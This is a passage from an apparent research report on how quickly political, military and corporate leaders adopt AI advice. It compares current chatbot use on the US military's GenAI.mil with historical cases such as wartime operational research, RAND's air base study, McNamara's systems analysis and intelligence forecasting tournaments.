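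Michael's explanation is that staff already used chatbots privately and knew what they could do, but the rules at work were unclear. Once the department provided a chatbot, they used it. This supports the fast case on access, since a determined leadership got a million people onto a new system in two months. It also supports part of the slow case, because ChatGPT had been on the market for about three years before the platform opened. The Department of War announced in February 2026, in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, that it would add ChatGPT, but did not launch it until the end of August.

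The number of GenAI.mil users is a poor measure of how much they use it. Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", which is hard to reconcile with figures published three weeks earlier. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and just over 57 million prompts, an average of about 44 prompts per user in more than five months. If just the first million users had sent one prompt a day from early February, they would have sent about 100 million by late May. Either most people used the platform occasionally, or a minority used it heavily and the rest had barely tried it.

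A weekly count is more informative, and one appeared in September. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. Both figures are higher than the total number of users the department had reported three weeks earlier. Perhaps several hundred thousand people joined when ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, became available, or perhaps officials count users in different ways.

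Some staff use the platform because they were ordered to. In December, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told all staff to start using it at once and wrote that AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). An employee can satisfy that order by asking a chatbot to tidy an email, even if she doesn't trust its judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reports mixed reactions among early users. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a pop-up advertising the platform appeared so suddenly that staff in one Army office wondered whether hackers had sent it. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, or about one user in thirty.

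Most of the work that officials describe is drafting, searching and processing. Michael's examples included job descriptions and an annual report to Congress that would take five hours of staff time instead of 200. An AI agent that an Army team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Army recruiters have a chatbot that can tell them which waiver an applicant needs. This is advice about what to do, but unlike strategic advice, it comes from approved guidance and someone can check it the same day.

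Some staff may be asking for advice on larger matters. The Department of War lists planning and policy, along with logistics and administration, among the uses of its version of ChatGPT. A planner could ask it which of two supply routes is safer and change his plan based on the answer. But the department has cleared ChatGPT and Grok on the platform only for unclassified work, including some sensitive material, and a war plan would normally be classified. Michael said he was talking about "the average employee", not the warfighters in Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East.

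The best-known case of a commander consulting a chatbot is Major General William Taylor, who in October 2025 led the Eighth Army, which consists of all US Army forces in South Korea. When a reporter asked what questions he put to chatbots, he answered that "chat and I" had become really close lately. According to U.S. Forces Korea's *Maj. Gen. William D. "Hank" Taylor AUSA Media Roundtable Transcript* (2025), he then talked about leadership and how individuals make decisions, and said he was trying to build models to help with "personal decisions" that affected his organisation and its readiness as well as himself. He had said earlier that his forces used AI to analyse supplies and write weekly reports.

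Taylor may have asked how people make good decisions in general, or about a decision he was facing. DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads* describes him as relying on AI to help shape how he leads, and other outlets made stronger claims. An Eighth Army spokesman, Jungwon Choi, then said that Taylor used no AI tool to make personnel, operational or command decisions. According to Choi in The Blaze's *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*, Taylor had tried public chatbots and Army-approved models to learn what they could do.

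Choi's denial may not rule out that Taylor took advice from a chatbot. An officer who describes a problem to a chatbot, changes his mind and gives a different order has still made the decision himself, and a spokesman could truthfully say so. Taylor's own words support the claim that he used a chatbot, at least to learn about decision-making, but we can't tell from them whether its answers ever changed one of his orders.

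The reports closest to real military decisions concern Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, and they contain the least detail. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Defense Department used Claude, through a contract with the software company Palantir, to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of its president, Nicolás Maduro. Brookings repeats this in a photo caption, citing the newspaper. The help could have been summarising intercepted messages or recommending which night to strike, and only the second would make Claude an AI advisor.

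DefenseScoop writes that the military "reportedly" used AI tools extensively in the war against Iran, but it does not name Claude. Michael said on the record that people still drew up the target lists "independent of AI". He said AI could suggest when to hit a target that a person had chosen, given the weather and the position of American and allied forces. A commander who changed the time of a strike because of such a suggestion would be relying on an AI advisor, but Michael did not say that anyone had used AI this way in Iran. He has an interest in assuring the public that people choose the targets. Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the department over military uses of Claude, also has an interest in how the public sees its role.

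These accounts all concern how to carry out an attack, and the results of choosing when to strike are known within hours. The reports provide no evidence that anyone consulted an AI system about the strategic decision of whether to attack Venezuela or Iran at all.

### AI company executives

The heads of AI companies have the easiest access to AI of the three groups, because their own staff build the models and executives can use them before release. But there is much less public evidence of what they ask AI than there is about Kristersson's or Taylor's use. Most of what the companies publish about their own use of AI is about engineers and researchers.

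Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, but this figure does not measure the use of AI for strategic advice. An AI company's chief executive also has to decide how much computing power to buy, whether to release the next model and what to ask of governments. She could consult the model on all of these decisions or none of them without changing the share of research it leads.

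Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a decision of that kind in September 2026, when he published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Publishing it could affect his company's relations with its rivals, its investors and the White House. MeriTalk reports that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed calls for a slowdown, and that President Trump rejected the concerns behind them. Amodei might have asked Claude for the best case against publishing, or for a forecast of how Trump would react. We can't tell from a figure for research work whether he did, or whether an answer changed the essay.

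The figure is indirectly relevant to how executives might come to trust AI advice. An executive whose researchers hand a quarter of their work to a model sees many examples of its judgment and may start asking it her own questions. But a good record on research tasks, which people can often check within days, is only weak evidence that the model would give good advice about when to release an AI system.

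Executives' statements about taking advice from their own models would need careful handling, because such statements also advertise the models, and executives who do take the advice may have commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. The most useful statement would name a decision and describe what the executive had intended to do before asking the model.

### What private use would hide

Some political leaders, at least one commander and a large part of the US military's staff are known to use AI. AI executives are known to have access to it and probably use it. The evidence does not show that anyone in these groups relies on AI's strategic advice, but they could do so without leaving much evidence.

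A minister can consult a chatbot on her own phone and tell nobody. The reaction to Kristersson gave other leaders a reason to keep their use private, so those who speak about it may be a small and unusually candid minority. A freedom-of-information request about ministerial business would not turn up a conversation that she regards as private. Her aides can also hide AI advice from her. If one of them asks a chatbot whether to withdraw the embassy's staff and puts the answer into a memo as his own view, the advice may change her decision even though she never consulted a chatbot herself.

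Official platforms leave more evidence of how people use them. GenAI.mil keeps users' chat histories, so the Defense Department could estimate how often users ask for a recommendation and how often they ask for a draft. The histories alone would not show how often the recommendations affected users' decisions, because they seldom include what a user intended to do before asking.

If leaders commonly rely on AI in private, the adoption lag is already shorter than the public evidence suggests, at least for questions they can ask without revealing secrets. But this reliance would be badly informed, because a leader who consults a chatbot alone and keeps no notes can judge its past answers only from memory, and she will probably remember some better than others. Nobody else can check the advice against what happened, and her successor has no record of when it was worth following.

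## How quickly leaders took up operational research and systems analysis

Leaders have had to decide how far to follow unfamiliar kinds of analytic advice before. In the Second World War, British commanders took advice from scientists who had never fought a battle, and from 1961 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, used economists to challenge his generals. Once a powerful person wanted such advice, it took between a few months and three years to come into use, but decades could pass before a powerful person wanted it. Advice that would move aircraft or money from one organisation to another met much stronger resistance than advice on tactics.

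The scientists called their work operational research. They studied records of actual operations to improve later ones. The economists practised systems analysis, which compares ways of reaching a goal, including untried ones, by their costs and likely effects. Systems analysis is closer to strategic advice, because there are often no past results to learn from.

### Scientists in the headquarters

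The British navy had a chance to use operational research in the First World War. A reserve officer named Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life, wrote a mathematical analysis of how to defend convoys, printed early in 1918. According to *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, nobody acted on it, and it stayed in the Admiralty's vaults until after the Second World War. If the method was ready in 1918, the navy took more than twenty years to adopt it.

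The air force started later and moved faster. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), dates the first research section to September 1939, when radar researchers under Harold Larnder joined the headquarters of Fighter Command. The physicist Patrick Blackett became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command in March 1941. Coastal Command had a full section by June and Bomber Command by September. That month Blackett made his case to senior staff at the Admiralty. He wrote in *Scientists at the Operational Level* (1941) that scientists could "help to avoid running the war by gusts of emotion". The Admiralty made him its chief adviser on operational research from 10 December.

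By 1942 all three British services had formal research groups, according to the Naval Submarine League's *World War II Operations Research*. The US Navy set up a group that year after reading Blackett's paper, and the US Eighth Air Force followed with help from Bomber Command's scientists. Operational research therefore spread from one headquarters to all three British services in about three years, during a war that threatened Britain's survival.

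Germany had nothing similar during the war. The Air Ministry's official history attributes this to Hitler's trust in his own intuition and the gulf between Nazi ideology and scientific thinking, though a British official account of German failings is unlikely to be neutral. Still, the contrast suggests that the pressure of war is not enough unless somebody at the top wants the advice.

Blackett described the work in a 1941 note that the Air Ministry reprinted. Scientists collected the records of an operation, such as six months of air attacks on U-boats, and used what they knew of the weapons and conditions to explain the results. They then looked for changes in tactics that would improve the results. He thought collecting the records was enormously useful in itself, because staffs often did not know what their operations were achieving.

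Scientists also knew how to reason about small numbers. In one of Blackett's examples, a technical department calculates that weapon A is 50% more efficient than weapon B, but in action A has two successes and B has four. An officer might well give up on A. Suppose, though, that crews used both weapons equally often and that A really is 50% better. Each success then has a 60% chance of being A's, and the chance that A gets two or fewer of the six is:

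0.4⁶ + 6 × 0.6 × 0.4⁵ + 15 × 0.6² × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.18

The better weapon would do this badly or worse almost one time in five. A minister who compared an AI advisor with her own staff on six decisions could be misled in the same way.

### How the scientists won commanders' trust

Commanders came to trust the scientists mainly by working beside them. The head of a section had direct access to the commander-in-chief, even though his official grade was only equal to a wing commander's. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, wrote that short attachments could never work as well as having scientists "share the life of the Command". In 1943, Fighter Command moved its section away from headquarters to a site near Watford. Cut off from the operations and intelligence branches, the scientists soon did worse work, and the section later moved back.

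Larnder's June 1943 memo for Coastal Command set out rules for the scientists' reports. Scientists were to ask officers for help early, show a draft to the branch it concerned, and send the report up with that branch's comments. They could write things within the command that would have been insulting from anyone else, a freedom Larnder compared to a court jester's, but they had to be discreet outside it. If a study found the best way to use some equipment and also found that Coastal Command had been using it badly, they should tell other commands only about the best way to use it.

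This discretion probably made commanders more willing to let scientists examine their mistakes, but it also made it harder for outsiders to learn how good the advice was or how often commanders ignored it. Similar discretion might make a commander more willing to accept an AI advisor, but it would also make the advisor's record harder for others to judge later.

The scientists also left the decisions, and the responsibility for them, to the officers, but not every officer welcomed the scientists. Air Vice-Marshal Donald Bennett complained that scientists had preconceived ideas and set out to prove them whether or not they were right. Air Chief Marshal John Slessor thought operational research essential to any modern air force, but he said it could only supplement strategic judgment that came from years of study and experience of war. He would rely on the scientists for part of a decision,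 but he wanted professional officers to judge the rest, such as how men would react to fear and fatigue.

A command could also have a research section and fail to consult it. Coastal Command's staff once decided to develop a 600-pound bomb to replace the 250-pound depth charge, at a meeting that no scientist attended. The Air Ministry says the decision was almost certainly a mistake, and the depth charge remained the best weapon of its kind throughout the war. In the Middle East, the air force set up a research section in February 1942 but brought it to full strength only after the Battle of El Alamein that autumn, when the most critical period for air operations was over.

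### The size of convoys

Blackett's best-known recommendation was to sail merchant ships across the Atlantic in larger convoys. The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous. It considered about 40 ships ideal and allowed no more than 60. (In the First World War, it had at first opposed convoys of any kind because they would make too big a target, as *Safety in Numbers* recounts.) After crippling losses in the autumn of 1942, Blackett's group looked for a remedy that the navy could use quickly, and compared losses over the previous two years. The figures come from Weapons and Warfare, a military history website:

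| | Average size | Share of ships lost | Ships lost per convoy (size × share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoys under 40 ships | 32 | 2.5% | 0.8 |
| Convoys over 40 ships | 54 | 1.1% | 0.6 |

A ship in a large convoy had been less than half as likely to sink. Blackett expected the Admiralty to resist, so his group spent several weeks working out why, partly from the accounts of captured U-boat crews. They broke the losses down into three factors:

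ships lost per convoy = chance that a U-boat sights it × chance that the U-boat gets past the escorts × ships sunk once it is inside

The group found that U-boats were almost as likely to sight a small convoy as a large one. A U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once inside, it sank the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because it always had more targets than it could attack. With the same density of escorts, large and small convoys would therefore lose the same number of ships on average, so doubling a convoy's size would halve the share lost.

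This accounts for most of the difference in the table. If a convoy lost 0.8 ships regardless of size, a convoy of 54 would lose 1.5% of its ships, compared with 2.5% for a convoy of 32. The actual figure was lower still, at 1.1%, perhaps because large convoys had denser escorts or because of luck.

The theory also showed that the Admiralty's own escort rule was inconsistent with the view that large convoys were more dangerous, because it gave them fewer escorts per ship. The rule allotted each convoy three escorts plus one for every ten merchant ships. Three convoys of 20 ships would therefore have five escorts each, or 15 in all, but a single convoy of 60 would have only nine. If ships keep the same formation and spacing, tripling their number makes the perimeter only about 1.7 times as long. Nine escorts could therefore guard the larger convoy about as densely as five guarded a small one,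 and all 15 could guard it about 1.7 times as densely.

According to a Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, Blackett asked himself before making the recommendation which size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to sail to America. The Admiralty gave new orders in the spring of 1943 after "some weeks of earnest argument", and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing the Atlantic. The process took about half a year, from the search for a remedy to the new orders.

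The review adds that losses then fell dramatically, but larger convoys were only one possible cause. More long-range aircraft had become available, escort carriers were arriving, and Allied aircraft had new radar that U-boats could not detect. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, blamed the escorts' radar for his defeat in a major convoy battle in May. The Admiralty therefore could not have judged the quality of Blackett's advice from the fall in losses. Its best grounds for trusting the advice beforehand were the two years of records and an explanation that naval officers could check against their own experience.

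### The recommendation that commanders resisted

Military History Now's *Slide Rule Strategy* (2023) explains that Blackett's convoy report also estimated the value of very-long-range aircraft, mostly American-built Liberators, in protecting convoys. The estimate raised the question of how to divide four-engined aircraft between protecting Atlantic convoys and bombing Germany. The Naval Submarine League's review recounts that Blackett's analysis of how to use bombers gained no support until the United States insisted.

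The evidence for sending more bombers to sea may have been weaker than the evidence for larger convoys. It is hard to compare a merchant ship saved with a German factory destroyed, and records of past convoys could not settle the matter. But the recommendation would also have taken aircraft from Bomber Command, whose leaders believed that bombing Germany was the best way to win the war. Larger convoys were slower and put more strain on ports, as Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* points out, but they did not take aircraft away from any commander.

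Churchill also had a personal scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, who favoured bombing German cities and whose statistical section often advised on general economic policy. A prime minister whose scientific advisers disagree can follow the one he already trusts, and a political leader with two AI advisers could do the same. When the two systems disagreed, their advice would change her decision only if she had no favourite, or if the one she trusted less had a record too good to dismiss.

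### RAND's study of air bases

The next case tests whether analysts could persuade commanders without wartime results to show them. In 1951, the US Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation it funded, how to choose overseas bases for its bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematician by training, led the study and changed the question to how the Air Force should base its whole bombing force. His team combined the distances from bases to targets, enemy defences, sources of supply and the places from which the enemy could attack the bases. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) estimated how these distances would affect the cost of extending the bombers' range, the cost of supply, and the number of bombers lost in the air and on the ground.

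In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) suggested that the same bombers could fly over 2.5 times as many missions in a fixed period from overseas bases as from the United States. At a ratio of 2.5, overseas basing is worse if the enemy can destroy more than 60% of the force before it takes off, because 40 surviving bombers overseas can fly only as many missions as 100 at home. This assumes that the bombers in the United States survive. Wohlstetter's team concluded that overseas bases were too exposed. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling.

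The team presented the findings in 92 briefings, by the usual count. Most of the resistance came from Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers and had its own plans for them. The Air Force's leaders in Washington accepted the main recommendations in late 1953, some months before the final report came out in April 1954. Adoption therefore took less than two years from the first findings and about two and a half years from the original question.

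No war ever tested the recommendation, so the Air Force had to judge it by the argument and by its opinion of the people who made it. RAND had some standing by then. According to its own history (RAND, 1996), its founders had asked for access to the Air Force at all levels and freedom to choose their own research, and its staff visited factories, supply depots and flight lines. RAND credits this "spirit of trust" for its influence. That claim needs some discounting because RAND is describing its own success, and the 92 briefings show that Wohlstetter still had to answer objections despite the trust between the institutions.

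An AI advisor could in principle shorten that stage a great deal by answering every officer's objections separately on the same day. It might also be persuasive when it was wrong. An officer in 1953 could at least ask how Wohlstetter had estimated bomber losses on the ground, and take the answer to an expert with no stake in it.

### McNamara's analysts and the budgeting system

McNamara was willing to use systems analysis from the start. When he became Secretary of Defense in January 1961, he brought in economists from RAND, including Charles Hitch as comptroller and Alain Enthoven, who later headed the Systems Analysis office. They had developed their methods before he arrived. Enthoven and Rowen (1961) wrote *Defense Planning and Organization* while still at RAND to explain their approach to defence planning to other economists.

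The Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) made these methods part of the department's routine:

1. In the planning stage, officials set objectives and compared ways of reaching them.
2. In the programming stage, they grouped forces by purpose and projected the costs over several years. Air Force missiles and Navy submarines that could both deter a nuclear attack appeared side by side, even though different services owned them.
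3. In the budgeting stage, they turned the first year of the resulting programme into a request to Congress.

The department used the system within a year of McNamara's arrival, for the first budget his team prepared. Analysts at the top of an organisation could have an effect quickly because they worked directly for the decision-maker. Radin notes in *The Evolution of the Policy Analysis Field* that early policy analysis units across government also served top executives.

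The analysts' power also made them unpopular. Officers who had spent their careers choosing weapons now had to defend their choices to economists in their thirties. American Heritage's *Why Military Can't Get Figures Right* attributes the hostility partly to the analysts' youth and occasional lack of tact, and partly to their methods. The analysts also had rivals among McNamara's own staff. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Glenn Kent, an Air Force general, describes a competition between Systems Analysis and the research and engineering office, whose head, Harold Brown, had McNamara's trust. Brown had Kent analyse every kind of programme that could limit the damage from a nuclear attack. McNamara could therefore hear from more than one group of analysts.

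In *How much is enough?*, Enthoven and Smith defend the system, arguing that a secretary needs analysts independent of the services because each service favours its own weapons and missions. Without such analysts, he can only accept the services' proposals, divide the money by some fixed rule, or rely on intuition. Their critics replied that the analysts understated whatever they could not count, such as morale or an enemy's will to fight.

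Vietnam made the dispute bitter. Critics blamed McNamara's faith in numbers for a war in which the army measured progress by counts of enemy dead, which officers had reasons to inflate. Enthoven and Smith reply that their office had little part in decisions about the war, and that the government did too little systematic analysis of it. Either McNamara relied on fast but misleading feedback, as the critics claim, or the secretary best known for using analysts barely used them on his most important decision, as Enthoven and Smith's account implies. Neither account supports the idea that a leader who relies on analysis for budgets will also rely on it, with good reason, for decisions about war.

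### The failure in civilian agencies

President Johnson fully supported the budgeting system and in August 1965 ordered most civilian agencies to adopt it. The budget office stopped requiring it only six years later, in 1971, under President Nixon.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) had been bound to fail. In *PPBS*, Wildavsky (1967) distinguishes two kinds of efficiency. Under pure efficiency, someone else sets the objective and the analyst finds the cheapest way to meet it. Under mixed efficiency, the analyst changes the objective to suit the money available. Suppose a health department wants clinics in 100 poor towns. An analyst who finds a cheaper design for the clinics is pursuing pure efficiency. If he finds that the department can afford only 60 clinics and proposes a vaccination programme instead, he has made a political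 decision that was meant for others. Members of Congress who represent the towns that lose their clinics will see it as political too.

Wildavsky also objected, more practically, that nobody knew how to do programme budgeting. A Senate subcommittee reprinted his paper *Rescuing Policy Analysis from PPBS* (Wildavsky, 1969), in which he wanted to save the analysis from the paperwork. Agencies had to produce large amounts of analysis on a fixed schedule, whether or not anyone intended to use it, and officials could comply with the order without letting the analysis change any decision.

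The Pentagon kept the system after McNamara left in February 1968 and still uses a version of it, though his successors gave the military services more say and the analysts less. The system survived there partly because the department needed a way to plan the costs of weapons that take a decade to build. Most civilian agencies had less use for it, fewer trained analysts, and goals that their supporters did not want anyone to compare.

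### Comparing the cases

| | Wartime operational research | RAND's air bases study | Systems analysis in the Pentagon | Budgeting system in civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method ready | By 1939, or 1918 for convoys | 1952 | By about 1960 | Disputed |
| First use | 1939 | 1953 | 1961 | 1965 |
| Routine use | By 1942 in most home commands | None, as it concerned one decision | By 1962 | Required from 1965, but often only on paper |
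| Lag | About three years for the air force, over twenty for the navy | Under two years | About a year after McNamara arrived | Never ended |
| Patron | Commanders-in-chief | Air Force leaders in Washington | McNamara | President Johnson |
| Speed of feedback | Days to months | None | Years, or none for nuclear forces | Years, with disputed measures |
| Threat to existing experts | Low for tactics, high for the division of bombers | High for Strategic Air Command | High for the services | High for agencies and their allies in Congress |
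| After the patron left | Survived, on a smaller scale | RAND kept its role | Survived with less influence | Dropped in 1971 |

The patron's power explains the differences in lag better than fast feedback does. The air bases study had no feedback at all, yet the Air Force accepted it within two years. McNamara could impose systems analysis in a year because he controlled the budget, while Wohlstetter had to convince one officer after another. An order from the top was not enough in the civilian agencies, however, where hundreds of officials had to do the analysis and few wanted it.

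Feedback may matter more for whether a method lasts. Wartime scientists could show commanders results within months, and several air marshals wanted them to stay after the war. The civilian agencies had few results to show by the time a new president took over. But these are only four cases, and two involve the same method in different parts of one government.

These cases give some support to the forecast that leaders will adopt AI advice in a rush after a shock. Operational research spread in wartime, and the navy turned to larger convoys after a disastrous autumn. But McNamara introduced systems analysis during the Cold War without being prompted by any single disaster. The wartime rush also depended on earlier preparation. British scientists had worked on air defence since the mid-1930s, so in September 1939 Fighter Command could take on a group that already knew its radar. Appleyard's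 convoy analysis was little help because nobody in 1939 remembered it.

### Whether the same would happen with AI

The famous cases probably make leaders look quicker to adopt new methods than they are, because historians write about methods that changed something. Appleyard's paper is known only because someone happened to find it, and other ignored proposals have presumably been lost. Suppose leaders adopt three of ten useful methods after an average of two years and never adopt the other seven. Someone who studied only the three would conclude that the typical lag is two years, even though most of the methods were never adopted.

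The bias could also run the other way, because few people would write a history of a method that leaders adopted without a struggle, such as reading graphs. If AI advice spreads that easily, the disputes over bombers and budgets are poor precedents for it. The cases are better evidence of which kinds of advice meet resistance than of how many years adoption will take.

The earlier methods also had people who argued for them. Blackett spent weeks gathering evidence for an Admiralty that he knew would object, and Wohlstetter's team gave 92 briefings. A chatbot gives advice only when someone asks it a question, so its advice may also need a human advocate, such as an aide who brings its answer to the meeting and defends it. The company that sells the system will readily supply one, but a salesman is less credible than a scientist who works in the commander's headquarters.

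The biggest change since the 1940s is that leaders can try a new source of advice much more easily. At the end of March 1945, the air force's commands had 200 scientific officers doing operational research, and the air force had struggled to find enough of them. A commander who wanted a section had to get permission, recruit people and give them desks, data and access to his staff. A foreign minister today can put a question to a chatbot in a minute. This should shorten the early stages of the adoption lag from years to days, at least for questions that contain no secrets. Blackett's sections had to work in or near operations rooms because the records they needed were too secret to send elsewhere, and a cheap chatbot does not remove that obstacle.

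Trying a chatbot also takes less commitment than setting up a research section did. A commander who had fought for a section had a reason to use it, and its scientists learned his problems first-hand. A minister who tries a chatbot out of curiosity can stop using it without losing anything, and nobody in her ministry will notice.

Among today's leaders, AI company executives are in the position most like McNamara's. They own the tools, employ the experts and can order their staff to use both. Judging by his example, they could make AI advice a routine part of budgets and research plans within about a year of deciding to. Vietnam is a reason to doubt that they would consult it in the same way when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

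## How intelligence services and governments took up forecasts and computer models

McNamara wanted his analysts' advice before they joined the Pentagon. Half a century later, US intelligence agencies paid for two forecasting systems, but neither found a patron like him, and the agencies' analysts hardly ever cited them. Both systems are close precedents for an AI advisor because they answered foreign policy questions with probabilities that people could score afterwards. By contrast, a Soviet computer model and a British epidemic model reached national leaders quickly, though neither had a comparable record of tested forecasts.

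### The prediction market

In 2010, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies and IARPA, the agencies' research arm, opened a prediction market on the government's classified network. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, tell its history. It worked roughly as follows:

1. Administrators posted a question with a deadline, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon by a certain date.
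2. Participants bought and sold options that paid out if the event happened. They traded in points, because trading for money could have created conflicts of interest.
3. The price served as the crowd's forecast. If an option that pays 1 point trades at 0.60, the market puts the chance of a test at about 60%.
4. Anyone who disagreed had a reason to trade. An analyst who thought the chance was 75% could expect to gain 0.15 points on each option she bought at 0.60, and her buying would push the price up.

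The market gathered about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, but one person who knew it well estimated that analysts had cited it in 10 to 20 finished reports in all the time it ran.

No agency wanted to run the prediction market permanently. The National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments on behalf of all the agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that they should not operate a finished system because the agency exists to develop new methods. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

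Analysts had less reason to use the market if it was no better than their own reports. Samotin and colleagues accept a finding that it was more accurate, but Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, disputes the comparison behind it. Ordinary reports seldom contain numbers, so five analysts had to read them and estimate what probability each report implied on a total of 99 questions. The same five also gave forecasts of their own. Converted to the scale from 0 to 2, the average Brier scores were:

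| Forecast | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| The prediction market | 0.38 |
| The reports, as the five readers interpreted them | 0.50 |
| The readers' own forecasts before reading | 0.39 |
| The readers' own forecasts after reading | 0.30 |

The reports did no better than a constant answer of 50%, but Mandel argues that the method may explain this result. Extracting a number from a long report is hard, and the readers' interpretations closely followed their own opinions. Working alone, the five readers did about as well as the whole market. After reading the reports, they did slightly better than the market, though the difference could be due to chance. Market participants could also choose which questions to answer, while analysts who write reports usually can't. Mandel concludes that the study neither confirms nor rules out a benefit from the market, and he proposes giving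 analysts and the market the same questions from the start.

### The forecasting tournament

The evidence is stronger for the second system, which came out of a tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. According to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015), IARPA asked academic researchers in 2010 for better ways to combine many people's judgments. Five university-led teams began competing in 2011, as Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* recounts, and after two years IARPA stopped funding all but one of them. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock at the University of Pennsylvania. Its method had five steps:

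1. Volunteers put a probability on each question directly, such as 75% for yes and 25% for no. This is called a prediction poll, and it is easier to take part in than a market.
2. The project trained them to notice their own biases and to start from base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before.
3. It put some of them in teams, which improved their forecasts.
4. It identified the most accurate people, the superforecasters, and gave their forecasts more weight.
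5. It combined the forecasts into one probability and moved that probability further from 50%.

The last step needs explaining. Suppose three people each put the chance of a coup at 70%, and each has a different reason. Each stays at 70% partly because of what he doesn't know, but the three together know more than any one of them. A simple way to allow for this is to convert the probabilities into odds, take their geometric mean and raise it to a power greater than 1:

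combined odds = (average odds)^a

A probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. If a is 2, the combined odds are 5.44, which is a probability of 84%. The value of 2 is only an illustration, and researchers choose a by testing it on past questions. The method can make a crowd's forecast more accurate, but an official given the 84% figure might reasonably ask where it came from, since nobody in the crowd had gone above 70%.

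The tournament produced over a million forecasts on 500 questions. According to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*, a forum post that relies on the project's own account, the project's best forecasts beat the rival teams' by 35–72%. They also beat the agencies' prediction market, whose traders had access to secret information. The post gives that margin as about 34%, while *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) gives it as 25–30%.

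The forecasts that beat the intelligence analysts came from thousands of ordinary forecasters as well as several dozen superforecasters, according to Oliver, who checked the comparison for a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Popular accounts often credit the superforecasters alone. Another participant pointed out that the volunteers received gift cards, so they may have had more reason to make an effort. It is therefore unclear how much of the margin came from talent, the formula or motivation. An agency that only wanted better forecasts would not have needed to know, because it could have adopted all three.

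The agencies circulated the project's training material among analysts, but nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put forecasts from prediction polls into finished reports. IARPA later tested systems that combined human and machine forecasts, which it reported were 10% more accurate than a baseline of people alone. That research ended in May 2020, the year the market's funding expired.

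### What officials said about the failure

Between June 2021 and May 2022, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence, from regional analysts to a National Security Advisor. They began with five hypotheses from earlier research about why organisations ignore useful tools, and counted how many interviewees' answers fitted each one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What it means |
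|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing in their careers from using the tool, and no office is responsible for it |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision-makers do not find numerical probabilities useful |
| Perceived accuracy | 48% | People doubt that the forecasts are accurate, or do not know that they are |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | The tool takes too much time or effort |
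| Opacity | 8% | People do not trust a method they cannot follow |

The bureaucratic obstacles were partly organisational. No agency was responsible for bringing new analytic methods into all the others, and one interviewee remarked that "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible". The market also threatened some people's standing, because it gave a junior analyst's forecast the same weight as her manager's and recorded who had been wrong. *ACE Forecasting*, an official account of the tournament, also reports that analysts were reluctant to give numbers that others could score, and that letting them forecast anonymously helped.

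Treverton (2016), in *New Tools for Collaboration*, found a similar obstacle to chat rooms and wikis in the same agencies. Each agency produces finished reports under its own name, and every report passes through several layers of management. As long as this continues, he argues, analysts will use shared tools to discuss a subject but seldom to write the report. Analysts could similarly consult an AI system every day without mentioning it in the reports that ministers read.

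People who cited a lack of interest often meant that the forecasts did not help anyone decide. One argued that most important foreign policy choices do not depend on whether an event's probability is 20% or 40%. The difference matters only when the decision-maker's threshold for action lies between the two, so administrators who did not know that threshold could not tell which questions were worth asking.

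Doubts about accuracy were sometimes extreme. A former analyst said he had no idea the market was valuable and thought it was for bored colleagues without a proper job. Several other interviewees said that analysts and policymakers would have used the forecasts more if they had known the market's track record. The market had years of scores, but some of its potential users had never heard of them. These interviews suggest that a record of an AI advisor's performance could encourage people to use it, but the record has to reach them first.

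Most interviewees who complained of a lack of interest thought a single senior champion could solve the problem. If an under-secretary asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would have a reason to include it. Another interviewee suggested putting some forecasts in the President's Daily Brief, the president's morning intelligence summary, because other offices would then want theirs included too. Similarly, systems analysis spread through the Pentagon because McNamara demanded it.

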